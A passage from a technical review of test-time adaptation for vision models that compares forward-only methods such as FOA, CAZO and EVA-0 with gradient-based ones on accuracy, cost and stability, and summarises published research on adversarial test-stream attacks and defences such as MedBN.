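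ZOTTA's loss minimises entropy and matches the mean and spread of features averaged over all the image patches. On ImageNet-C with ViT-Base, entropy alone gave 60.6% accuracy, feature matching alone 65.5%, and both together 66.6%. These results took ten forward passes per image, and with two passes accuracy was 61.7%. ZOTTA also raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ViT-Base from 53.5% to 64.8%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, from 34.7% to 38.9% on difficult mathematical questions. TENT reached 39.6% on the same questions.

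CAZO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes how the random directions are drawn. It adjusts a small module added to the third layer of ViT-Base and draws each direction from

$$u\sim\mathcal N(0,\tilde H^{-1}),$$

where $\tilde H$ is a diagonal matrix that estimates the curvature for each parameter. CAZO thus takes small steps where the loss curves sharply and larger ones where it is flat. This is useful only if the curvature changes slowly, because the estimate comes from earlier batches. Zhang and colleagues found that the main curvature directions from one step captured about 90% of the curvature at the next, measured with large batches of 512. However, CAZO does not measure curvature directly. It uses a running average of squared gradient estimates, which also contain the noise from the random directions.

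CAZO reached 69.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C with 20 two-sided estimates per batch, or 40 forward passes per image. Ordinary random directions reached 62.9% with the same number of passes. CAZO's accuracy was 65.2% with four passes and 67.2% with eight. On quantised models, it reached 67.8% at 8 bits and 61.2% at 6 bits, compared with 61.8% and 55.6% for ordinary random directions.

### EVA-0: using both perturbed outputs

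ZOA spends one of its two passes on an unperturbed prediction, which leaves only a one-sided estimate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-0*, obtain a two-sided estimate and a prediction from the same two passes. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output and $J$ contains its derivatives with respect to the parameters, then for a small step

$$f_{\theta\pm\mu z}(x)=f_\theta(x)\pm\mu Jz+O(\mu^2).$$

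Averaging the two outputs cancels the middle term, so the result is close to the unperturbed output. For example, for $\theta^2$ at $\theta=3$, steps of 0.1 in each direction give 9.61 and 8.41, which average 9.01 instead of 9. The approximation fails if the steps are too large. ViT-Base's accuracy stayed between 66.2% and 66.7% for step sizes $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.1, but fell to 59.5% at 0.2.

### A separate perturbation for each image

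Most SPSA methods apply the same perturbation to every image in a batch, so even a large batch explores just one direction. EVA-0 draws a separate direction $z_i$ for each of the $B$ images:

$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\ell(\theta+\mu z_i;x_i)-\ell(\theta-\mu z_i;x_i)}{2\mu}\,z_i.$$

The estimate still takes two forward passes per image. Only the normalisation layers differ between images, so the rest of the network can process the batch as usual. To avoid storing every random direction, the program saves the seeds and regenerates each direction when needed.

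Chen and colleagues compared the estimates with the gradient from backpropagation on the same batch. Using a separate perturbation for each image raised the average cosine similarity from 0.015 to 0.190. Averaging explains most of this increase. If all the images had the same gradient, $B$ independent directions would raise the typical similarity by a factor of about $\sqrt B$, or eight for a batch of 64, because the noise partly cancels while the components along the gradient add up. Each slope now comes from one image's loss instead of a batch average, which is a drawback, but this evidently mattered less. At a similarity of 0.190, the estimate is still about 79 degrees away from the gradient.

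The idea also helps other methods. When Chen and colleagues added separate perturbations and EVA-0's loss to CAZO, its accuracy with three passes rose from 61.9% to 67.3%.

### Lower entropy from longer logits

A model can reduce its prediction entropy without changing any predicted class by multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44. This can also happen with backpropagation, but it is more likely with random search because a steep slope in the direction that scales the logits adds noise to the update in every other direction.

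Suppose a model has two parameters, the first of which only increases the norm of the logits while the second improves the predictions, and the gradient is $(10,1)$. The direction $(1,1)$ gives an estimate of $(11,11)$, and $(1,-1)$ gives $(9,-9)$. Both estimates have the right sign for the first parameter, but the second estimate has the wrong sign for the useful one. The two estimates average to the true gradient, but a short test stream may have too few steps for the errors to cancel.

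Chen and colleagues measured this effect on blurred images with ViT-Base. To separate real improvement from longer logit vectors, they also computed the entropy after rescaling all logit vectors to the average length in the source model.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy | Entropy after rescaling | Logit length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 35.6% | 3.39 | 3.33 | 32.4 |
| Random search | 46.7% | 2.43 | 3.20 | 37.1 |
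| Backpropagation | 55.3% | 1.50 | 2.65 | 40.2 |

Random search reduced the entropy by 0.96, but by only 0.13 after rescaling the logits. Backpropagation lengthened the logits even more, but much more of its entropy reduction remained after rescaling (0.68 of 1.89). Random search still improved accuracy by 11 points, so lengthening the logits did not prevent all useful learning.

EVA-0 removes the reward for longer logits by giving both perturbed outputs the same length before it computes their entropies. If $o$ is one of the two logit vectors and $\bar o$ is their average, it uses

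$$s(o)=\frac{\lVert\bar o\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,o-c,$$

where $c$ is a running average of the logits. Subtracting $c$ counters a second shortcut, in which the model assigns every image to the same few classes. To test both changes without the noise of random search, Chen and colleagues used backpropagation on images sorted by class, with a ResNet-50 that has group normalisation. Ordinary entropy gave 23.8%, below the unadapted model's 31.4%. Rescaling raised accuracy to 31.7%, and subtracting $c$ as well raised it to 48.0%.

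When source statistics are available, EVA-0 also matches the mean and spread of the features. To do so for one image at a time, it keeps running averages of each feature $h$ and its square. It adds the new image to both and recovers the variance from

$$\operatorname{Var}(h)=\mathbb E[h^2]-\mathbb E[h]^2.$$

### Weight drift

These methods carry updated parameters or prompts from batch to batch, so they can drift as gradient-based methods do. Random search adds to the drift because most of each update is noise. If every step had the same length and a random direction, the distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 28 step lengths after the 782 batches of one corruption. Later steps would be unlikely to reverse this drift, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction back to the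 start. CAZO, which has no mechanism to limit drift, reached 69.0% with a reset before each corruption but 65.3% without resets.

EVA-0 uses the source weights as an anchor. For one image in 64, it perturbs the parameters along the line towards the anchor instead of in a random direction. The loss then determines whether the update moves closer or further away. After every update, EVA-0 also replaces 0.1% of the current parameters with the source values:

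$$\theta\leftarrow0.999\,\theta+0.001\,\theta_0.$$

Over 782 batches, this pull alone would remove about half of any earlier displacement. Too strong a pull prevents learning. Without resets, the ResNet-50 reached 45.6% with this setting, 43.5% with no pull and 39.1% when the source values had a weight of 10%.

### Results of EVA-0

On ImageNet-C, with the model reset before each corruption, EVA-0 raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.5% to 66.7% with source statistics and to 64.6% without them. FOA reached 66.3% using 28 forward passes, while ZOA and FOZO reached 61.3% and 61.7% using two. Zhang and colleagues report 67.5% for ZOA on the same benchmark, so small differences between papers mean little.

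The next table shows how each part affected the ResNet-50 with group normalisation.

| Version | Reset before each corruption | No reset |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Modified entropy | 39.5% | 29.2% |
| Feature matching | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Both losses | 41.3% | 35.4% |
| Both, with separate perturbations | 44.9% | 40.8% |
| Full EVA-0, with anchor | 45.4% | 45.6% |

Separate perturbations helped in both settings. The anchor made little difference with resets but added almost five points without them. Another experiment in the same paper reports 37.0% without the anchor, which would make the anchor's benefit larger. On a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, the extra pass gained three points, with EVA-0 reaching 34.7% compared with 31.7% from recomputing the statistics.

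EVA-0 also improved quantised versions of ViT-Base. With source statistics, the 6-bit model became more accurate than the unadapted 32-bit one.

| Precision | No adaptation | ZOA | FOZO | FOA, 28 passes | EVA-0 | EVA-0 without source statistics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 bits | 54.1% | 59.0% | 58.4% | 63.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| 6 bits | 47.7% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 59.9% | 57.9% |

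The methods differed most clearly when images arrived one at a time. On the ResNet-50 with group normalisation, ZOA and FOZO fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing, while EVA-0 kept 45.4%. Their loss caused the failure, not SPSA itself, because a single image has no spread to match. ZOTTA avoided this problem by keeping four earlier images, and reached 67.4% with ViT-Base. FOZO also did worse with large batches, where it makes fewer updates and explores fewer directions. Its accuracy fell from 35.6% with batches of eight to 25.1% with batches of 256. EVA-0 stayed between 45.2% and 45.5% at every batch size.

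EVA-0 lost little accuracy on streams dominated by one class at a time, where ViT-Base reached 66.0% with EVA-0 and 62.5% with FOA. Its gain was smaller on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, where it raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 59.2% to 62.6%. The average with ZOA was 60.6%.

The method can also adjust prompts when the weights are inaccessible. Using only its modified entropy, it reached 64.1% with two passes and 66.1% with 26. Like B2TPT, it still has to insert vectors into the model. *Adapting in the Dark* argues that, for models behind an ordinary interface, zeroth-order methods need too many queries and become unstable without labels. Its method instead gets gradients from a small local model.

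## Malicious samples in the test stream

An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. It affects only its own prediction, because a fixed model treats each input separately. But if a service adapts on a batch that contains several users' images, one user's images can change the predictions for other users' unaltered images.

### Attacks through shared statistics

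*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how malicious images in a test batch can change the predictions for other images. They can do this through the shared batch-normalisation statistics or through the parameters that methods such as TENT update. The main attack used only the statistics, so it also works on methods without a backward pass. If $m$ of the $n$ images in a batch raise a channel's activations by $L$, the batch mean rises by $mL/n$, and the layer subtracts this amount from every image's activations. The attacker chooses images whose combined effect over many channels and layers changes the prediction for another image.

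This attacker knows the model's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but cannot change the training data. The table shows how often the attacker made the model assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen harmless image. The model recomputed its statistics on batches of 200 images, and the corruptions were of medium severity.

| Test data | 2.5% malicious | 5% | 10% | 20% |
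|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 25.9% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 46.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 80.8% | 99.5% | 100% | – |

TENT's gradient steps offered little protection against the attack, which still succeeded in 98.7% of attempts on ImageNet-C with 5% malicious images. When the aim was to cause as many errors as possible, 10% malicious images raised the error on the harmless ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%. These tests put no limit on how the malicious images could look. When the changes to them had to be almost invisible, the attack needed 32 malicious images, or 16% of the batch, to reach a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C.

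Blending in the source statistics weakens the attack, because a source weight of $\tau$ multiplies the displacement of the mean by $1-\tau$. Wu and colleagues gave the source statistics a weight of 0.6 and used them alone in some of the last layers. When 10% of the images were malicious, this roughly halved the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C with little loss of accuracy. Schneider and colleagues' formula protects large batches much less, since $N=16$ gives the source statistics a weight of only 7% in a batch of 200.

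### MedBN: replacing the mean with the median

Suppose a channel has these activations for ten images:

$$0.2,\;0.4,\;0.6,\;0.8,\;1.0,\;1.0,\;1.2,\;1.4,\;1.6,\;1.8.$$

The ten values have a mean and median of 1.0. If an attacker replaces the first value with 20.2, the mean rises to 3.0, but the median rises only to 1.1. Subtracting the new mean makes all nine harmless values negative, whereas subtracting the new median gives most of them the same sign as before the attack. A single value can move the mean any distance, but the median stays within the range of the harmless values as long as they are in the majority.

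Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, apply this to batch normalisation. For each channel, they compute

$$\eta=\operatorname{median}(x_{ihw}),\qquad \rho^2=\frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{i,h,w}(x_{ihw}-\eta)^2,$$

and use $\eta$ and $\rho^2$ in place of the batch mean and variance. The method needs no retraining and no gradients.

The variance is still an average, so an attacker can inflate it. In the example, the standard deviation rises from about 0.5 to 6, which shrinks the differences between the harmless images by a factor of 12. Park and colleagues also tried estimating the spread with a median, which gave strong protection but reduced accuracy substantially.

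The tests of MedBN assumed an attacker who knew the model, the defence and the whole batch. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch on the CIFAR datasets and 10% on ImageNet-C. The corruptions had the highest severity.

| Measure | Centre used | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success of targeted attack | Mean | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| | Median | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
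| Error under general attack | Mean | 31.0% | 59.8% | 81.5% |
| | Median | 22.3% | 48.6% | 69.7% |
| Error without attack | Mean | 14.9% | 40.1% | 66.6% |
| | Median | 15.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% |

The protection therefore lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 2.9 points when nobody attacks. It also weakens as the malicious share grows. With 40% malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the targeted attack succeeded 38.3% of the time against MedBN and 99.5% against the mean.

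Running statistics also help defend against malicious samples. When the running average gave earlier batches 80% of the weight, the targeted attack succeeded 18.2% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, 8.7% on CIFAR-100-C and 11.0% on ImageNet-C. Combining the running average with MedBN reduced these rates to 8.7%, 1.6% and 0.3%.

A median cannot help when most of the batch is malicious. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, altered every image in the stream. On PACS, TENT's average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 27.8%, and was about 25% with MedBN added. Part of the drop came directly from altering the images being classified, which alone reduced the unadapted model's accuracy from 80.1% to 37.6%. But TENT started about five points above the unadapted model and ended about ten below it, so adaptation probably added to the damage.

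Koziak and Guo's own defence averages predictions over several altered copies of each image and gives less weight to copies that disagree with the rest. The defence kept TENT's accuracy at 79.8%, but an attack designed with it in mind defeated it.

### Attackers who know less

Few attackers can see other users' images or follow a model's parameters as they change. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, therefore assume that the attacker knows only the original model and their own inputs, and must attack during adaptation. The malicious images arrive in separate batches, so any harm must carry over from one batch to the next. The test is still severe in some respects, because half of the stream is malicious and each pixel can change by up to 30% of its full range.

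The table gives error rates on the harmless images. CoTTA and ROID are gradient-based methods that limit how much or how fast the weights can change.

| Test data and method | No attack | Attack adapted from Wu and colleagues | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |
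| ImageNet-C, TENT | 63.5% | 67.2% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-C, CoTTA | 63.0% | 64.1% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-C, ROID | 53.4% | 57.0% | 59.9% |

The unadapted models had errors of 43.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 82.1% on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, every method tested had a lower error than the unadapted model, even under attack. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT did not, because it has no safeguard against bad updates. Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the risk.

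All the methods in this study update weights by gradient descent, so the error rates do not apply directly to forward-only adaptation. The study's observation that malicious images acting only through batch statistics have little effect on images in other batches does carry over. If a method recomputes its statistics for every batch and keeps nothing from earlier batches, an attacker has to get malicious images into the victim's batch.

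An attacker who can add images to the test stream may not need to see the other images in it. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the original model but not the adaptation method or other users' inputs. The attack affects only images that contain a trigger, such as a patch placed on a real object. On ImageNet-C with TENT, 92.3% of the images with a patch received the attacker's label, compared with 0.1% without the attack. The class frequencies of predictions for other images barely changed, which makes the attack hard to notice. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the earlier studies, because the trigger also changes the victim's image.

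### How long malicious content persists

When a method keeps information between batches, an attack in one batch can affect later ones. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, tested four methods, including DUA, which updates running statistics without gradients. Their attacker cannot see the model's parameters or outputs, and prepares images using a separate model trained on similar data. They found the methods generally vulnerable. The most striking result was for a gradient-based method that updates the feature extractor, where ten malicious images reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%.

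Under DUA's update rule, an attack has the greatest effect at the start of the stream. The first ten images together make up 55% of the running statistics, and they still make up 15% after 100 images. Ten images that arrive after the first thousand make up only about 5%, and this share halves after about 140 more images.

The same calculation gives the persistence of malicious content in other methods, at their standard settings.

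| Method | Kept between batches | How long malicious content remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed batch statistics, LAME | Nothing | Current batch only |
| Activation shifting | Running mean feature | Half its weight is gone after 7 batches |
| PEA | Running mean and covariance | Half its weight is gone after 34 batches |
| NEO | Mean of all features so far | Permanently, but diluted as the stream grows |
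| PTA | One visual prototype per class | Half its weight is gone after later images add a total probability of 14 to the class |
| T3A, ADAPT | The most confident features of each class | Until more confident features replace it |
| AdaNPC | Confidently labelled features | Indefinitely, unless someone removes it |

These figures describe weight, not damage, because a feature far from the others can matter even with a small weight.

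### Prototypes, caches and search

No published study appears to have attacked test-time caches, prototypes or forward-only search directly, so the risk to forward-only methods must be inferred from how they work. The closest work covers other settings. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who alters some of the labelled examples used to adapt a model, but these are a fixed set rather than a test stream. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) covers poisoning when many devices personalise a shared model at test time.

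Selecting features by confidence is unlikely to keep malicious ones out. Park and colleagues found that malicious images tended to have low entropy. These images made up 20% of the total before filtering by entropy or confidence, and at least 15% of what remained afterward. Nguyen and Nguyen found that their malicious images had lower entropy than harmless ones. Such images would easily enter the stored set in T3A or ADAPT and be hard to displace. *RADC* (2026) also considers class separation and uncertainty in the features when it fills its caches, but its reported experiments cover ordinary distribution shift, not attacks.

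Scaling features to length 1 limits how far any one of them can move a prototype. If a prototype is the average of 16 such features, replacing one moves the prototype by at most $2/16=0.125$ and changes its similarity to any image by no more than that. Batch-normalisation activations have no comparable fixed limit. A change of 0.125 could still matter in a model like CLIP, where much smaller differences in similarity can decide a prediction.

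Wrong labels can also spread. *R.I.P* (2024) attacks continual adaptation by reusing the model's incorrect predictions so that updates reinforce them. AdaNPC, which classifies later images by a vote among stored ones, could have a similar problem. T3A is less vulnerable, although a malicious feature can still distort a prototype.

Activation shifting and NEO limit an attacker in another way, because a shared shift cannot target a single image. A shift large enough to change a confident prediction would probably change many other predictions too, making the attack easier to notice.

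In FOA, malicious images can affect which prompt the search selects, and every image in the batch then receives that prompt. The attacker does not control the random candidates, so it should be difficult to steer the search precisely. Each image has limited influence through the entropy term, since entropy cannot exceed $\log 1000\approx6.9$ with 1,000 classes. The term that matches feature statistics has no such limit and may be the easier target.

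### What a reset removes

A reset can remove malicious content only if it clears everything the method has kept. For FOA, this includes the mean and covariance of the search distribution and the running feature mean. PACE and ZOA also store earlier solutions for reuse, so a harmful solution could return after the current parameters are reset. Resetting between batches also cannot stop an attack that works within a single batch, such as the one by Wu and colleagues.

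Resets can also make a model more vulnerable to malicious samples. DUA gives the most weight to the first images after a restart. PEA restarts its statistics when prediction entropy rises suddenly, so malicious images that cause such a rise could account for much of the new estimate.

Keeping users' data separate avoids these problems. A service can form a separate batch for each user and store no shared state, or use a method such as AugBN or LeanTTA that adapts to each image independently. Wu and colleagues note that single-image methods avoid the risk but usually perform worse than batch methods. If conditions are steady, a service can also compute the statistics once on trusted images and then freeze them, so later inputs cannot affect one another.

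## Accuracy, cost and stability compared with gradient-based adaptation

Most comparisons are between complete methods that differ in loss, adjustable parameters and optimiser all at once. Niu and colleagues varied the three separately for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, so their results give the clearest measure of what gradients add.

### The same loss with and without gradients

The unadapted model has an accuracy of 55.5%. The full loss, which FOA uses, combines entropy with the mismatch between test and source statistics.

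| Adjusted parameters | Loss | Gradient descent | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Normalisation layers | Entropy | 59.6% | 0.1% |
| Normalisation layers | Full | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Prompt | Entropy | 50.7% | 44.9% |
| Prompt | Full | 64.6% | 65.4% |

With the full loss and a prompt, CMA-ES did slightly better than gradient descent, so giving up the gradient did not reduce accuracy. The choice of loss and parameters mattered more. Under gradient descent, replacing entropy with the full loss raised accuracy by 10.9 points when adapting the normalisation layers and by 13.9 when adapting the prompt. Adapting the normalisation layers instead of the prompt added another 5.9 points. The main benefit of gradient descent here is that it can adapt the roughly 38,000 normalisation parameters, on which CMA-ES fails.

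The comparison on the prompt may slightly favour CMA-ES. FOA searches on a batch before predicting, whereas TENT predicts first and then updates. If the gradient runs followed TENT's order, they predicted each batch after one fewer update.

The 70.5% is also hard for forward-only methods to match. CAZO, which uses curvature estimates to choose its random directions, came close with 69.0%, but needed 40 forward passes per image. However, gradient descent on the normalisation layers had worse calibration, with an expected calibration error of 7.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for CMA-ES on the prompt.

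Niu and colleagues saw the same trade-off between accuracy and calibration on Gaussian noise with two other networks. Switching from FOA's search to gradient descent on the normalisation layers raised accuracy from 22.6% to 33.6% on a ResNet-50 and from 49.6% to 56.5% on VisionMamba. Calibration error also rose, from 1.7 to 12.8 points on the ResNet-50 and from 4.3 to 13.6 points on VisionMamba.

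In a newer test of the same kind, on blurred images, Chen and colleagues found that random search achieved a little over half of backpropagation's accuracy gain when both minimized the same entropy loss. The test covers only one corruption, and plain entropy suits random search badly because it can be lowered by making the logit vectors longer.

Gradients probably still help even with a better loss. Using EVA-0's modified entropy, backpropagation reached 48.0% accuracy on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, while EVA-0's own search reached 40.7% with that entropy alone. The test streams differed, but backpropagation had the harder one, in which images were sorted by class. TENT and DeYO, both gradient-based methods, each lost more than five points when images came in that order.

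### Why the ranking depends on the amount of data

Murphy et al. adapted ViT-Base on 512 images of each corruption, while Niu et al. and Chen et al. used all 50,000. SAR, CoTTA and DeYO are gradient-based methods with safeguards. SAR skips uncertain images and favours weights around which the loss is flat. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the model. DeYO minimises entropy only on confident images whose predictions depend on the object's shape.

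| Method | Backward pass | 512 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | No | 55.6% | 55.5% |
| LAME | No | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| T3A | No | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| Activation shifting | No | – | 59.1% |
| NEO | No | 59.2% | – |
| TENT | Yes | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| CoTTA | Yes | 55.9% | 61.7% |
| SAR | Yes | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| DeYO | Yes | – | 65.7% |
| FOA | No | 58.4% | 66.3% |
| EVA-0 | No | – | 66.7% |

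With a batch size of 64, 512 images make only eight batches. TENT predicts the first batch with the source model, and the average image is predicted after only 3.5 updates. The full set gives 782 updates, enough for small steps to add up.

NEO estimates only a mean. The sampling error of a mean falls with the square root of the number of images, so 64 images reduce it to an eighth of its value for one image, and more images can reduce it only a little further. Activation shifting, which makes nearly the same correction, did no better with 50,000 images than NEO did with 512.

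FOA improves with more data because it gets more rounds of search, but this explains only part of the difference between the columns. Murphy and colleagues list FOA with two forward passes per image, but the 66.3% result used 28. With two candidates, FOA reached only 59.6% on the full set.

A single corruption strongly affects the averages in each test. In the small test, NEO raised accuracy on reduced contrast to 58.2%, while TENT reached 36.9%. Without that corruption, NEO's average lead over TENT falls from about three points to less than two. In the full test, TENT collapsed to 2.3% accuracy on fog. On the other 14 corruptions, TENT averaged 63.7% and FOA 65.8%, so most of FOA's 6.7-point overall lead came from fog.

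FOA and EVA-0, the forward-only methods at the top of the table, also match the test features to stored source statistics, which the gradient-based methods do not use. Without these statistics, EVA-0 is less accurate than the gradient-based DeYO, with 64.6% versus 65.7% on ViT-Base and 40.7% versus 45.3% on the ResNet-50 with group normalisation.

Gradient-based and backpropagation-free methods are closer in accuracy on natural shifts. Niu and colleagues measured average accuracies across ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch of 62.4% for SAR, 62.7% for TENT, 62.9% for CoTTA and 63.0% for FOA. T3A reached 60.7% and the unadapted model 59.9%. On DomainNet, Chen and colleagues measured 59.4% for TENT, 61.4% for DeYO and 62.6% for EVA-0.

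### Memory and speed

Chen and colleagues ran ViT-Base on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Frames per second | Memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 1 | 0 | 29.0 | 917 MB |
| TENT | 1 | 1 | 14.0 | 3,425 MB |
| DeYO | 1–2 | 0–1 | 10.1 | 3,186 MB |
| SAR | 1–2 | 0–2 | 7.0 | 3,425 MB |
| ZOA | 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 918 MB |
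| EVA-0 | 2 | 0 | 14.1 | 919 MB |
| FOA | 28 | 0 | 1.0 | 924 MB |

CoTTA ran out of memory. All the forward-only methods used about as much memory as plain inference, but FOA was 14 times slower than TENT. At one frame per second, a batch of 64 images takes more than a minute.

The memory saved by avoiding backpropagation depends heavily on batch size. Niu and colleagues found that, on a desktop graphics card, TENT needed 426 MB and inference 346 MB with single images. With batches of 64, TENT needed 5,165 MB and inference 819 MB. Each extra image in a batch added about 75 MB to TENT's memory use and about 7.5 MB to that of inference. TENT with batches of four used 648 MB, less than inference with batches of 64. FOA's often-quoted 24-fold saving compares an 8-bit model with 32-bit TENT, and the 8-bit figure is an estimate. At equal precision and batches of 64, the saving is about sixfold.

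TENT and EVA-0 run at the same speed because TENT's backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass. TENT leaves the weight matrices fixed, so it can skip computing their gradients.

Niu and colleagues also timed each method on 50,000 images, which allows a comparison at roughly equal running time:

- TENT took 259 seconds, and FOA with two candidates took 255. Both reached 59.6%.
- SAR took 517 seconds and reached 62.7%, while FOA with four candidates took 497 and reached 60.9%.
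- FOA with 28 candidates took 3,386 seconds to reach 66.3%.

On a faster card, Chen and colleagues measured 355 seconds for DeYO and 3,597 for FOA, which was only 0.6 points more accurate. EVA-0, by contrast, reached 66.7% in 241 seconds. T3A needs only a single forward pass, but it took 235 seconds on the desktop card, twice as long as plain inference, because it also maintains features for 1,000 classes. Some gradient-based methods are far slower. MEMO, which adapts to each image using many altered copies, took more than 11 hours.

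### Evaluations that count time

A standard test waits for a method to finish each batch, but a camera keeps recording. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) therefore uses a stream that delivers data at a constant rate. If $r$ samples arrive per second and method $g$ processes $R(g)$ per second, its relative adaptation speed is

$$C(g)=\left\lceil\frac{r}{R(g)}\right\rceil,$$

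where the brackets mean rounding up. A method with $C=1$ keeps up with the stream. With $C=4$, three more batches arrive while it adapts to one, so it can use only a quarter of the data for adaptation.

Suppose a camera delivers 28 frames per second to the Jetson, a rate the unadapted model can keep up with. Each adaptation method can adapt on only one batch in every $C$, where $C$ is 2 for TENT and EVA-0, 3 for DeYO, 4 for SAR and 28 for FOA. Of the 782 batches in one corruption, TENT and EVA-0 could adapt on 391, while FOA could search on only about 28. FOA's advantage over TENT on the full set would probably shrink or disappear, since it depends on many rounds of search.

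*Tempora* similarly attaches an arrival time to every batch and scores predictions on correctness and timeliness. In one of its examples, a method that cleans up each input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, runs 810 times slower than plain inference. If batches arrived as fast as plain inference could process them, all 782 batches of a corruption would arrive before this method finished the first.

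### Stability without resets

Chen and colleagues tested on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another, with and without resetting to the source model before each. Their ResNet-50 uses group normalisation.

| Method | ViT-Base, resets | ViT-Base, no resets | ResNet-50, resets | ResNet-50, no resets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 55.5% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| TENT | 59.6% | 63.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
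| CoTTA | 61.7% | 48.2% | 31.5% | 34.4% |
| SAR | 62.7% | 61.9% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| DeYO | 65.7% | 58.5% | 45.3% | 13.2% |
| ZOA | 61.3% | 61.1% | 37.3% | 36.5% |
| FOZO | 61.7% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 31.0% |
| FOA | 66.3% | 66.6% | 35.3% | 16.8% |
| EVA-0 | 66.7% | 67.0% | 45.4% | 45.6% |

Without resets, TENT's accuracy on the ResNet-50 fell from 24.2% on the first corruption to 6.3% on the second and 0.8% on the third. DeYO, which had a strong result with resets, did well on all three kinds of noise, reaching 47.9% on the last, but then dropped to 9.2% on the first kind of blur and below 1% from the frost corruption onwards.

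FOA also collapsed, although it computes no gradients and doesn't change the network's weights. Its accuracy stayed close to the unadapted model's through the snow corruption, then fell to 25.1% on frost and 2.3% on fog, and never recovered. On this network, FOA adjusts a small convolution in front of the model, and a bad setting carried over from earlier batches can degrade every later prediction. SAR and CoTTA, which do use gradients, both stayed more accurate than the unadapted model. Stability seems to depend more on whether a method controls its accumulated changes than on whether it uses gradients.

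Carrying changes forward from one corruption to the next can also help. TENT's average accuracy on ViT-Base rose without resets because it reached 70.0% on fog, whereas with resets it collapsed to 2.3%. Adapting to the earlier corruptions probably gave it a better starting point.

The order of the corruptions also affects the results. Across three orderings on the ResNet-50, FOA averaged 18.8% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and SAR averaged 36.7% with a standard deviation of 2.6. EVA-0 varied by only 0.04 points. Even with resets, TENT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across three random seeds, so small differences based on a single run of TENT mean little.

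When images arrived sorted by class, SAR and DeYO reached 64.7% and 64.5% accuracy on ViT-Base, ahead of FOA's 62.5% but behind EVA-0's 66.0%. But on shuffled images, FOA led SAR by 3.6 points.

These experiments include no closed-form method. Murphy and colleagues tested the version of NEO for changing conditions on randomly ordered corruptions, with 512 images of each. It was more accurate than CoTTA, and only SURGEON, a gradient-based method designed to save memory, did better. The whole stream had fewer than 8,000 images, about a hundredth of the 750,000 in Chen and colleagues' test, so the result is weak evidence of long-term stability. But NEO's mean cannot drift the way weights can, because it depends only on the features of the unchanged network.

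### Tissue slides, comments and birdsong

Liu and colleagues compared TACT, their trimming method, with both families on several datasets. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless. Both come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts. The table gives accuracy for Camelyon17 and ImageNet-R, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group for CivilComments, and macro F1 for birdsong.

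| Method | Backward pass | Camelyon17 | CivilComments | Birdsong | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | No | 62.3% | 55.4% | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| T3A | No | 70.0% | 56.4% | 26.2% | 41.8% |
| FOA | No | 58.4% | – | 27.0% | 41.5% |
| TACT | No | 70.2% | 71.8% | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| TENT | Yes | 62.3% | 55.4% | 23.2% | 42.1% |
| TAST | Yes | 83.0% | 56.6% | 26.1% | 41.1% |
| SHOT | Yes | 80.3% | 13.9% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
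| TACT with gradient training | Yes | 83.7% | 72.0% | 31.3% | 48.8% |

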